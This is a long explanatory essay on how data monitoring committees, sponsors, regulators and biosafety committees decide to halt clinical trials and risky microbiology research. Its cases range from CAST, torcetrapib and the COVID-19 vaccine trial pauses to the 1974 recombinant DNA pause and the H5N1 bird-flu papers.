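A written charter sets out what the committee will examine, which statistical boundaries it will use and whom it will advise. The need for one became clear in RESOLVD, a pilot trial of heart failure treatments in 769 patients, which had neither a charter nor boundaries. When the committee unanimously recommended stopping for safety, the trial's leaders disagreed. An expert panel then found no clear evidence of harm but saw no reason to overturn the committee's recommendation. Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*,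 found that 13 recent charters broadly met a standard published in 2005. DeMets (2013), in *Data monitoring committees*, complained that charters were starting to look like legal contracts, which committees can't always follow when something unexpected happens.

The committee receives two reports. The open report covers enrolment, data quality and other matters that the investigators and sponsor may discuss. The closed report compares the treatment groups, and normally only the committee members and the statistician who prepared it see it. The committee relies on this statistician for its data, and experts disagree about how independent the statistician must be. Some would accept a member of the trial's own analysis team, while others want somebody completely separate. If the statistician works for the drug's manufacturer, the trial must have rules in advance about what he or she may tell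 colleagues.

### Why investigators don't see the results

A trial's own investigators are kept away from its results, even though they know the patients best, because early results often mislead people. Investigators who see them may stop enrolling patients, or steer the sickest ones away from the group that seems to be doing badly.

In *Data Monitoring Committees*, the statistician Fleming (2018) compares ten trials from each of two American cancer research networks. One network showed interim results only to its monitoring committees, and enrolment didn't decline in any of its trials. The other shared results more widely. Enrolment declined in five of its trials, and two stopped early when they shouldn't have. Twenty trials is a small sample and the networks may have differed in other ways, but the difference is what you'd expect if sharing interim results more widely harms trials.

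Fleming also describes a trial comparing two HIV drugs in 467 patients. At the first look, 39 patients on one drug had developed AIDS or died, against 19 on the other. Six months later the count was 91 to 77, and by the end it was 130 to 130. An investigator who had seen the first figures might well have refused to give anyone the drug that seemed worse.

This secrecy creates a safety risk, because the doctors treating patients don't know that a drug may be killing them. Only a handful of outsiders know, and they meet twice a year. Safety therefore depends heavily on the committee getting fresh data. Fleming puts the usual delay between the cut-off for clinical data and the meeting at six to nine weeks, and late reports can create false alarms as well as hide real harm. In a trial of oxygen therapy for lung disease, the committee nearly stopped treatment for the sickest patients in one group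 after seeing 12 deaths against 5. Two hospitals had been slow to report deaths, and the difference disappeared when they caught up.

### Stopping boundaries

If a drug has no effect, chance determines how deaths divide between two equal groups. The gap between the groups will typically be about the square root of the total number of deaths, or about 10 after 100 deaths. Dividing the actual gap by this typical gap gives a score called z. If statisticians look only once, at the end, a drug with no effect has a 5% chance of producing a z beyond 1.96 in either direction. This is the usual standard for statistical significance.

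A committee checks the data several times during a trial, and each check is another chance for a false positive. At the 1.96 threshold, the false-positive rate rises to about 8% with two checks and about 14% with five. Five separate trials would have a 22.6% chance of producing at least one false positive, the same figure as for five people who can each stop an experiment alone. The rate is lower within a single trial because each check includes all the data from earlier checks.

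In 1979 O'Brien and Fleming published a solution that sets a very high threshold early and lowers it as data accumulate. For five evenly spaced looks, the thresholds are 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04, which keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Each is 2.04 divided by the square root of the share of the data collected so far. At the first look that share is one-fifth, so the threshold is 2.04 × √5, or 4.56.

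The table applies both rules to a trial that expects 300 deaths, as CAST did after its planners revised their estimate. The last two columns show how uneven the deaths must be before the result crosses each threshold.

| Deaths so far | O'Brien-Fleming threshold | Split needed at 1.96 | Split needed under O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.56 | 38 to 22 | 48 to 12 |
| 120 | 3.23 | 71 to 49 | 78 to 42 |
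| 180 | 2.63 | 104 to 76 | 108 to 72 |
| 240 | 2.28 | 136 to 104 | 138 to 102 |
| 300 | 2.04 | 167 to 133 | 168 to 132 |

The O'Brien-Fleming rule requires the same gap at every look, 36 more deaths in one group than in the other. That gap is very large after 60 deaths but modest after 300. The investigators also lose almost nothing by agreeing to the early looks, because the split they need at the end differs by only one death in each group from the split they would need at a threshold of 1.96.

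The HIV trial shows why the early threshold has to be high. Its first result, 39 to 19, has a z-score of about 2.6. A committee using a threshold of 1.96 would have declared one drug better, although the two performed equally well by the end of the trial.

A committee may also have to defend a high threshold against people who want the answer sooner. In a colon cancer trial that Fleming describes, it was clear by spring 1988 that the treatment delayed the cancer's return, but too early to know whether patients lived longer. The FDA and the National Cancer Institute reviewed the results in confidence that summer, and the results became public a day later. A former director of the cancer institute then criticised the committee in *Science*. The survival results crossed the threshold in autumn 1989, and longer follow-up confirmed them, with about 56% of treated patients alive after seven years,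 against 43% of the others.

### Why harm needs less proof

If the CAST committee had used the O'Brien-Fleming thresholds for harm, it would have had no statistical grounds to stop in April 1989. There had been 33 sudden deaths and cardiac arrests on the drugs and 9 on placebo, a gap of 24 when the rule requires 36. The committee instead used a boundary from Lan and DeMets's more flexible method, which allows the data to be analyzed at any time and can be made less strict early in a trial. The combined results for all three drugs had crossed that boundary.

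Many trials now require less evidence to stop for harm than to stop for benefit. Investigators want to be very sure before claiming that a drug works, because the claim will change how doctors treat people. They rarely need to prove to the same standard that a drug is dangerous, and patients who volunteered for a trial shouldn't have to keep dying to make the evidence more certain. A missed stop does more harm than a false one, so a lower probability of harm should be enough to stop.

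The trial of moxonidine, a heart failure drug, required stronger evidence to stop for benefit than for harm. To stop for benefit after a quarter of the data, its monitoring committee needed a result that chance would produce only once in 10,000 trials of a useless drug, while the threshold for harm was once in 20. The committee recommended stopping after 46 deaths on the drug and 25 on placebo, a gap of 21. With 724 deaths expected overall, an O'Brien-Fleming boundary with five planned analyses would have required a gap of about 55.

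Not all trials use such lopsided boundaries. In *Introduction to Case Studies Showing Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman review nine trials in which a treatment did harm, most of which used equally strict boundaries in both directions. One reason for caution is that early signs of harm can also disappear. One of the nine, a trial of hormone therapy, had an early excess of heart disease deaths that chance would produce only about 2% of the time. The committee let the trial continue, and by the end the two groups had almost identical rates of heart attack and heart disease death.

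Stopping a trial before the evidence is convincing can also harm people outside it. If CAST had ended after a few deaths, many cardiologists might have dismissed the result and kept prescribing the drugs. DeMets and Friedman say the committee weighed this danger against its duty to the patients in the trial. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, puts participants first, but it doesn't specify how many deaths justify stopping a trial.

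For these reasons, most committees treat boundaries as advice. In a trial of the blood thinner clopidogrel, the results crossed the boundary for benefit, but the committee continued the trial because it wanted to know more about bleeding in the brain. Another committee recommended stopping a trial of daclizumab, a drug for complications of stem cell transplants, because more patients were dying on it, even though the main outcome hadn't crossed a boundary. Following a fixed rule would have led to the wrong decision in both cases, or at least a less informed one. But discretion also allowed the CAST-II committee to wait those three months.

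### The sponsor still decides

CAST was an easy case in one respect, because its sponsor had no drug to sell. The maker of flecainide told doctors that it had supplied the drug and placebo but otherwise "did not participate". When a company sponsors a trial of its own drug, it may have spent years and a lot of money on the drug by the time it receives a recommendation to stop.

The FDA's 2006 guidance says the monitoring committee advises the sponsor, and the sponsor or its steering committee generally appoints the members. FDA rules require a monitoring committee only for emergency research on patients who can't give consent. In February 2024 the agency published a draft to replace the 2006 guidance, and in January 2025 the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators, adopted a new version of its rules for running trials. Both leave the committee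 as an adviser. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, an international guide to writing trial plans, likewise says the committee's main job is to recommend whether a trial should continue, change or stop. It says members should be "completely uninvolved in the running of the trial" and free from unfair influence, even indirect, by any person or institution involved in it.

The sponsor usually chooses and pays the committee's members, so their freedom from influence is hard to guarantee. A committee in a company's trial passes the test of seeing the evidence directly but does poorly on the tests of appointment and pay. Members have far less at stake than the company, but those who enjoy the work and hope to be asked again have a reason not to seem difficult. *Ethical preparedness of data monitoring committees (DMCs) to oversee international clinical trials* (2024) reports interviews with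 22 members, many of whom found recruitment somewhat exclusive. Only one had received training specifically for the role.

The contract can add to the pressure on committee members. According to Fleming, sponsors often propose terms that would require members to protect the sponsor against legal claims, but he thinks the sponsor should protect the members. Members who fear a lawsuit may judge a trial differently. Overall, Fleming thought in 2018 that the system had not improved in ten years.

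A sponsor can be more cautious than its monitoring committee. In ALLHAT, a large blood-pressure trial, the committee narrowly voted to keep giving patients the drug doxazosin. NHLBI, which sponsored this trial as well as CAST, asked a second group to review the data. That group unanimously recommended stopping the drug, and NHLBI did. The override made the trial safer, but NHLBI is a public agency. A company with the same power could seek a second opinion that favoured continuing.

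Most trials have no such committee. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* (Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues, 2008) found that 470 of 1,772 randomised trials in eight leading journals, or 27%, reported having one. *SPIRIT 2025* gives a similar figure of 29% for trial plans approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003, and about 40% for trials on the main American registry. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* gives 14% for trials that included children. These figures don't show how many dangerous trials lack a committee, because published papers may not mention one and the FDA considers one unnecessary for most trials, particularly short ones that aim to relieve symptoms.

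If a company rejects its committee's advice to stop, the ethics board at each hospital can still act on that advice. But the boards normally depend on the company or the investigators to tell them about the advice.

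## Stopping trials fast: torcetrapib and the COVID-19 vaccines

A sponsor is most likely to ignore a monitoring committee's advice when it badly needs the trial to continue. Pfizer was in that position in December 2006, when the committee monitoring torcetrapib, its most promising experimental drug, recommended ending the main trial. The makers of COVID-19 vaccines faced a different pressure in 2020, because delay could lead to deaths as well as lost sales. Pfizer accepted the advice overnight, and two vaccine makers paused their trials voluntarily. The serious disagreements were about when to restart and what to tell the public.

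### Pfizer's weekend

Torcetrapib raised levels of HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, and cardiologists hoped it would reduce the build-up of plaque in arteries. To find out whether it prevented heart attacks and deaths, Pfizer ran a trial called ILLUMINATE in 15,067 people with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. Half took torcetrapib with Lipitor, Pfizer's best-selling cholesterol drug, and half took Lipitor alone. The first patients joined in August 2004, and Pfizer planned to finish in 2009. The monitoring committee, which Pfizer hired, reviewed the results every month, but Pfizer couldn't see them.

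On Thursday 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, said publicly that torcetrapib could be among the most important new developments for heart disease in decades. The committee held its monthly review the next day. Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reported that it found 82 deaths among patients on torcetrapib and 51 among those on Lipitor alone. In a single review, a gap that wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A month earlier, the committee had told Pfizer there was no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007).

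Berenson (2006), in *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer*, reconstructed what happened next. The committee called the company on Friday evening. Pfizer's chief scientist, John LaMattina, heard the news at seven on Saturday morning and phoned Kindler. Senior executives were on a conference call by eight and decided to stop the trial less than three hours later. Pfizer told the FDA at four that afternoon, according to Patient Care, and began contacting the about 100 hospitals and clinics involved. Shortly after nine that evening, it announced that it had abandoned the drug entirely. The announcement said Pfizer had learned of the recommendation "today", although the committee had called the company on Friday evening.

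The decision meant writing off nearly $1 billion. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports that by the end of the trial, torcetrapib had raised the share of patients who had a cardiovascular event by 1.2 percentage points, or about 90 extra people in a group of 7,500.

An advisory stop can hardly work faster than this, but it was an easier test of advisory power than the money at stake suggests. Regulators would almost certainly have rejected a heart drug that increased deaths, so the hoped-for sales were already lost when Pfizer got the call. Continuing would only have cost more and made the company responsible for later deaths. The committee had also concluded that the results could not turn around in torcetrapib's favour. A sponsor has far more reason to resist when a warning is ambiguous and the product might still succeed. Pfizer had carried on despite an earlier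 warning of this kind: torcetrapib was known to raise blood pressure, a serious side effect for a heart drug.

### One committee for four vaccines

In June 2020 the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) set up a single committee to monitor government-funded COVID-19 vaccine trials. By the following spring its eleven members were monitoring trials of vaccines from Moderna, Johnson & Johnson, AstraZeneca and Novavax, with more than 100,000 participants in total. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial, which the US government didn't fund, had a separate committee.

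The monitoring board's members and staff described their work in *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials* (Joffe, Babiker and colleagues). NIAID's director invited the members to serve and the institute paid them $200 a meeting, so the companies controlled neither appointments nor pay. The board could only give advice. For each trial, that advice went to one person from the company, one from NIAID and one from BARDA, another federal agency funding the trials, so a company could not have ignored it without two government officials knowing.

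The companies still had some control over information. The statisticians who prepared the confidential reports worked under contract to the company running the trial, though they were otherwise independent. The committee's charter at first had no provision for its chair to discuss safety with the FDA, and the amendment that added one required the company's permission. The government wasn't neutral either, because it had agreed to buy hundreds of millions of doses.

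The committee avoided the usual problem of infrequent meetings by meeting on video, sometimes at weekends and at short notice, with a quorum of seven. It met more than 25 times in its first year. When reports of blood clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine emerged in Europe, the committee could check for the same problem in the other companies' trials, which a committee overseeing only one trial couldn't have done.

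Joffe and colleagues call these "perhaps the most politicized trials in history" but report no interference with their work. They are describing their own committee, and outsiders have little to check the account against. Corey (2021), in *Behind the Scenes Heroes*, had argued for a single committee and praised it warmly, but he wanted to know whether there had been tensions over any decisions and how much work such a committee could handle without losing accuracy. The trials had enrolled more than 2,000 people on some days.

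### The 2020 pauses

On 6 September 2020, AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford paused vaccinations in all trials of their jointly developed vaccine worldwide. A woman in the British trial had developed symptoms consistent with transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. Johnson & Johnson paused its trials in October after a 25-year-old man had a blood clot in his brain that caused a haemorrhage. The table also includes a later pause, when Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was already in public use.

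| What stopped | Who paused it | Length | Who cleared the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca trials in the UK and Brazil | The developers | About a week | Each country's regulator |
| AstraZeneca trials in South Africa and Japan | The developers | Less than 47 days | Each country's regulator |
| AstraZeneca trial in the US | The developers | 47 days | The FDA |
| Johnson & Johnson trial in the US | The company | About two weeks | The company, on the committee's advice and after consulting the FDA; ethics boards also had to approve |
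| Johnson & Johnson vaccinations in the US, April 2021 | The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), by recommendation | 10 days | The FDA and CDC |

Baker (2020) reported in *AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine is back on track after getting the green light* that the British regulator recommended restarting after an independent review. The FDA agreed on 23 October, according to the University of Oxford's *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume* (2020). Every regulator reached the same conclusion, but the American one took almost seven times as long as the British one.

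The FDA had set a much tougher condition for restarting. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, American officials wanted details of every neurological event in anyone who had ever received the vaccine. Three former officials blamed AstraZeneca for supplying the data slowly, while some people working on the British vaccine effort were baffled by the delay. American officials already had doubts about the British trial, in which a measurement error had given some volunteers half the intended dose.

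The UK also had more to lose by waiting. It had ordered 100 million doses and was building its own production line for this vaccine, while some American officials had come to assume that Pfizer and Moderna would succeed and that AstraZeneca was dispensable. In the earlier arithmetic, stopping therefore lost less value for the US, so the same evidence could reasonably justify a longer halt there. Politics may have mattered too, though it could have favoured either a longer or a shorter halt. Steenhuysen, O'Donnell and Chander (2020) noted in *AstraZeneca resumes U.S. COVID-19 vaccine trial* that the news of both American restarts came ten days before a presidential election.

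The man's clot that led Johnson & Johnson to pause its trial was probably an early sign of a real side effect, though the pause looked like a false stop at first. He had received the vaccine, but the company concluded that it hadn't caused his illness, and on 23 October it announced that the committee had recommended resuming. No further cases appeared in the trial, but doctors reported similar clots after the vaccine went into public use, and the FDA and CDC recommended the April pause.

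The committee's advice to restart may still have been right, because waiting longer would have revealed very little. Finding out whether one clot was a coincidence required vaccinating far more people. European regulators put the reported risk of a rare brain clot after AstraZeneca's similar vaccine at about 1 in 100,000. AstraZeneca's American trial vaccinated about 20,000 people, so at that rate it had only an 18% chance of seeing even one case. The committee's finding of no increased risk of clots in that trial was therefore weaker reassurance than it sounded.

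Countries disagreed again in March 2021, as reports of clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine accumulated. Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended it, and Germany followed a few days later, while the European regulator advised continuing. Most countries soon resumed. Germany then counted 31 cases in 2.7 million doses, or about 1 in 87,000, with nine deaths, and stopped giving the vaccine to people under 60. Canada halted it for people aged 55 and younger, and the UK advised against it for those under 30. Age limits like these are partial halts, and they make sense when younger people gain less from a vaccine because COVID-19 is less dangerous to them.

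### The dispute over 79%

The committee's most public disagreement with a company concerned a press release. On Friday 19 March 2021, it approved AstraZeneca's interim analysis of 141 confirmed COVID-19 cases recorded up to 17 February. People familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg Businessweek that the committee had also warned the company to watch newer, unconfirmed cases in case they changed the result. The company looked at them, judged that they would make little difference, and announced on Monday that the vaccine was 79% effective, without mentioning that the number might change. NIH published almost the same figure that day in *Investigational AstraZeneca vaccine prevents COVID-19* (2021).

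That night the committee wrote to AstraZeneca and the two government agencies, accusing the company of choosing the figures "most favorable for the study" over the most complete ones. The members thought the true figure might be between 69% and 74%, according to Jordan News' *US health officials question AstraZeneca vaccine trial results*. The letter was private, but NIAID made the complaint public shortly after midnight, and the letter soon leaked to newspapers. AstraZeneca's executives said nobody had contacted them first to discuss the problem.

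Two days later, after rushing through 49 more cases, the company announced 76%. The three-point change could easily have been due to chance, and the new figure was higher than the committee had suggested. The committee had a good case that AstraZeneca should have disclosed the missing data, but a phone call might have led to the same correction with less damage to confidence in a useful vaccine. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, said the following week that he hadn't questioned the company's data.

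The committee had no power to make AstraZeneca correct anything. It got a correction quickly because a government agency received the same letter and was willing to publish the complaint. Most committees in company trials have no such support, and their members usually sign confidentiality agreements that last long after the trial ends. In 2017, Fleming and 17 co-authors asked what members could do if a sponsor's public statements, or its silence, raised serious ethical concerns. They noted that people had considered some form of mediation.

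### Rejected advice and leaked results

Sponsors and trial leaders sometimes resist a committee, as the leaders of RESOLVD did, or overrule it, as NHLBI did in ALLHAT. Fleming and colleagues describe leaks, and disputes over what sponsors disclose, as rare but don't give a number. Confidentiality makes any count difficult, and Snowdon, Elbourne and colleagues point out in *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC* (2015) that researchers seldom get to study these committees. If a sponsor quietly delays acting on a recommendation, the delay may never appear in the published record.

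One leak became public because it ruined the trial. Fleming doesn't name the trial, but it is probably LIGHT, a heart-safety study of an obesity drug made by Orexigen. In March 2015 the company disclosed results from the first quarter of the planned data, in which 35 patients on the drug and 59 on placebo had died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack or stroke. By the halfway point the totals were 90 and 102, so the drug group had more events than the placebo group after the leaked analysis, 55 against 43. The trial ended early because its leaders believed the disclosure had compromised it.

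Companies can also share safety information selectively. During the 2020 pause, AstraZeneca's chief executive described the British volunteer's symptoms on a private call with investors after the company refused to give the public any details. Committee members may also have reasons to go easy on a sponsor. *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* notes that the chair of the committee for one trial of Vioxx, a painkiller later withdrawn over heart risks, had financial ties to its maker.

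Surveys of committee members tell us more about training than about pressure. In an unpublished survey that Fleming cites, only 8% of members had received training in how committees work, and nearly all thought it would have helped before they first served. Several members had been sued or had to give evidence in legal cases over the previous decade. The risk of a lawsuit could push a committee toward stopping a trial or continuing it, since patients might sue if it continued and investors might sue if it stopped.

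A sponsor would find it harder to hide advice if it had to explain a refusal to someone else. *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, the plan for a Dutch trial in teenagers with bowel disease, has such a rule. If the sponsor decides not to follow the committee's advice in full, it must send the advice to the ethics committee with its reasons. The sponsor still makes the final decision, and the rule depends on its honesty, but it would violate the trial's plan by staying silent.

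### The cost of stopping too soon

If LIGHT had stopped at the first look, doctors might have believed that the drug prevented about 40% of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Trials that stop early for benefit often exaggerate it, because they stop when the results look unusually good. In 2010, Bassler and colleagues compared 91 such trials with 424 completed trials of the same 63 questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones. For example, if completed trials found that a treatment cut a risk by 20%, the stopped trials would typically report a cut of about 43%. The exaggeration was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, and formal stopping rules didn't remove it.

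Statisticians including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes objected that this comparison was unfair. Excluding the trials that stopped early also excludes the luckiest results, so the completed trials are slightly unlucky as a group.

Suppose many identical trials test a drug that saves 20 lives per 1,000 patients. Each trial has about an 80% chance of detecting the benefit and checks the results once, halfway through, against an O'Brien-Fleming threshold. About one trial in five stops early, and those trials report an average of 34 lives saved per 1,000. The others report an average of 18. The average across all the trials, weighted by how much data each collected, is exactly 20, but someone who reads only a stopped trial gets an inflated estimate. Stopping early may also discourage further trials that would have corrected it.

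The shared COVID-19 committee took some precautions against this problem. Some companies had intended to check continuously for benefit after only a small number of infections, and the committee persuaded them to use one or two planned checks instead. It accepted that the original plans were statistically valid but wanted every vaccine to meet the same standard of evidence before a trial stopped early.

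Trials stopped early for harm also tend to overestimate the harm. The count of 82 deaths against 51 may somewhat overstate torcetrapib's danger, because the committee acted when the gap was wide. An inflated estimate matters less here than in a trial stopped for benefit, because stopping for harm requires less proof.

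## Biosafety committees and the dangerous-virus experiments

People deciding whether to stop work on a dangerous microbe have to act before it kills anyone, whereas a clinical trial's monitoring committee can compare the number of deaths with a stopping boundary. Arguments about stopping work on a microbe are therefore usually about how likely an accident is and how far the microbe would spread. Since 1974, biologists, a city council, university committees, federal officials and the White House have all made that decision at different times in the United States.

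### The 1974 pause and the Cambridge vote

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to give a common gut bacterium genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters. When another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan in 1971, he phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

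In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment until they understood the hazards better. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic technique and had plenty to lose by waiting. Berg later wrote that everyone observed the pause.

These scientists had a stake in continuing their experiments, but they chose to stop without any evidence of harm. It probably helped that they all stopped together, because much of what a scientist loses by halting an experiment is the chance to be first, and nobody gets ahead during a general pause.

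The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to restart most of the work under graded safety precautions. The conditions for restarting therefore came mainly from people who wanted to do the experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the precautions into formal Guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976.

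On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether Harvard should do this research at all. High-school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. That spring, a Harvard committee had decided that the work would be safe in the university's biology laboratories, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Town-gown relations*. Some Harvard biologists disagreed, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause.

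In July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* explains that the moratorium covered only experiments for which NIH required the two highest levels of containment, so most genetic research in the city continued.

The council also asked for a citizens' board to study the hazards. Many people advised the city manager to fill it with supporters and opponents of the research plus a few neutral citizens. He rejected that plan in his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) because he thought it would breed antagonism. He appointed eight or nine people, depending on the account, including a structural engineer and, as chairman, a heating-oil dealer. Several worked in public health, but none did scientific research.

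In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines, with some extra local safeguards. Vellucci wanted to extend the ban by 90 days but had to settle for 30, Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually*. The Cambridge City Council adopted the board's recommendations on 7 February, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* adds that the vote was unanimous, with even the mayor in favour. The ordinance the council passed required, among other things, that each institution write a manual of its procedures.

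Newspaper accounts of how long the halt lasted range from six to nine months. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports a three-month halt and a four-month extension, which fits the dates of the two votes.

In hindsight, the scientists' pause and the Cambridge moratorium both look unnecessary. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, and NIH began loosening its rules in 1978. But the Cambridge moratorium delayed fairly little research, because Harvard hadn't finished building the laboratory that started the argument. The board also showed that outsiders with no training in the field won't necessarily shut everything down. Its members reached much the same answer as the experts, although they relied on the experts' Guidelines.

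### The university's own committee

The Guidelines required each institution to set up a committee, now called the institutional biosafety committee, to review this research. In 1978, NIH added a requirement for members from outside the institution. The committee must have at least five members who together have enough expertise to assess the risks. At least two must have no other connection to the institution and must represent the surrounding community, according to University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership*, which quotes the rules.

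Institutions have these committees because NIH makes following the Guidelines a condition of its funding, not because a statute created them. NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* explains that an institution that takes NIH support for this kind of research must apply the Guidelines to all of it, including projects with other funders. A private company with no NIH money can ignore the Guidelines unless a city, such as Cambridge, has made them local law.

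A researcher needs the committee's approval before starting riskier experiments, but can start a less risky group of experiments after notifying the committee, which reviews them afterwards. The Guidelines also require the committee to review projects periodically and report serious problems, but they don't list a power to suspend work already under way. Universities usually grant that power in their own rules.

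University leaders can stop work that the biosafety committee has approved. If they let riskier work go ahead without its approval, NIH can cut off money for that project and for other recombinant research at the institution. NIH therefore has more power than the committee over a university that resists, and the committee's power to block work depends heavily on the threat of lost funding.

The committee is also less independent than its two outside members might suggest. At UNT Health, a Texas university, the vice-president for research appoints the members for three-year terms and can reappoint them. Someone in that job normally wants the university to win more grants. A biosafety committee also mostly reads what the researcher wrote before the experiment, whereas a trial's monitoring committee receives results as they come in.

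### How well the committees have worked

In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Texas run by Edward Hammond, asked nearly 400 biosafety committees for their minutes. Some committees had not been meeting, and others sent minutes too thin to show what they had discussed. Margaret Race and Hammond reported more such failures in 2008. Hammond was a campaigner, and poor minutes don't prove poor judgement, but the committees that weren't meeting were in no position to halt an experiment.

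NIH has since tightened the rules on openness. Its *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* says committees may not conduct official business by email, and since June 2025 institutions have had to post committee minutes online. The minutes still reveal little about experiments that committees should have stopped but didn't. NIH publishes no count of the experiments that committees have refused or suspended, and a researcher may quietly change a risky plan before the committee votes.

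Texas A&M University is the clearest example of a failure. In February 2006 a laboratory worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, while cleaning equipment. Doctors diagnosed it in April. Federal law required the university to tell the CDC, but it did so only a year later, after Hammond had requested its records. The CDC ordered the university to stop its *Brucella* research that month. In June, after Hammond disclosed that three other workers had shown signs of exposure to Q fever, the CDC suspended all of the university's work on the most tightly regulated organisms.

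The signal-to-halt time was therefore about 14 months for the *Brucella* research and nearly 17 months for the rest. In 2008 the university paid a $1 million penalty. The CDC had clear legal authority over these organisms and acted quickly once it knew about the infection. But the people who already knew worked for the institution that stood to lose the research, and the CDC found out only because a man with no power over the laboratory kept asking for documents.

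In October 2022, researchers at Boston University published a draft paper on a hybrid they had made from two strains of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice in one experiment, while the original strain killed all of them. The university's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the project. Officials at NIAID, the part of NIH that funds this field, said the team should have consulted them first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and had no duty to consult NIAID.

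By then the experiments were over, so there was nothing left to halt. Both sides could also be right about the rules. A biosafety committee mainly checks whether a laboratory can contain an organism safely, so it may not think it is allowed to answer the harder question of whether anyone should make the organism at all.

NIH proposed a broader role for the committees in August 2026. The draft rules in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover research with all biohazards, including unmodified disease-causing microbes, and would cut paperwork for low-risk work. The draft followed six regional listening sessions and closed for comment on 19 October. Listening sessions can reveal what annoys researchers and safety staff, but they can't measure how often committees approve work they should have refused.

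### The bird-flu papers

The question of whether to make a dangerous organism at all had already come up in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two NIH-funded teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal stand-in for people in flu research.

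NIH had reviewed both projects before funding them, and biosafety reviewers in both countries had approved the laboratories' containment. Outsiders began to object publicly in the autumn of 2011, after Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta that September and both teams had sent papers to journals. People outside the approval system therefore had no chance to object until after the viruses existed.

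The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts it had set up in the mid-2000s. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work. The board could only give advice about publication, but the journals agreed to wait.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on this type of H5N1 research. Like Berg's group, they stopped together. They also kept control of when to restart, and the pause lasted much longer than planned. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* calls it a year-long moratorium, which is accurate to within a few days. In January 2013 the researchers announced that the pause had served its purpose and that work could resume in countries that had settled their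 safety rules. The United States hadn't quite settled its rules, so scientists who relied on US funding had to wait a little longer.

By then the advisory board had changed its mind. On 30 March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing from the researchers, it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 to support publishing the main parts of Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clearer that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died, so the virus looked less deadly than early reports had suggested. Officials had also found no practical way to send the missing details only to scientists who needed them. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

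New facts are a good reason to reverse a recommendation, but the way the board got them drew criticism. Michael Osterholm, a member who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained to NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. He thought the board had heard too much from people with an interest in publication and too little from disinterested experts. NIH had funded the research and set the meeting's agenda, and it would receive the board's advice. Even with independent members, the board could still have depended on an interested party for its evidence.

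The Dutch government had a stronger tool, the legal power to stop publication. It told Fouchier he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to an American journal, because the information could help somebody build a weapon. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. But again, officials could use their power only after the experiment was over.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

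Two years later, the government decided to stop some experiments before they began. A run of accidents in the summer of 2014 had shaken confidence in federal laboratories. CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax, other CDC staff had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on NIH's campus.

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The term here means research that makes a virus better at causing disease or at spreading between mammals through the air. Officials asked scientists who already had funding to pause voluntarily. NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014) reports that Kawaoka replied that he would start no new projects and would consult NIH about those under way.

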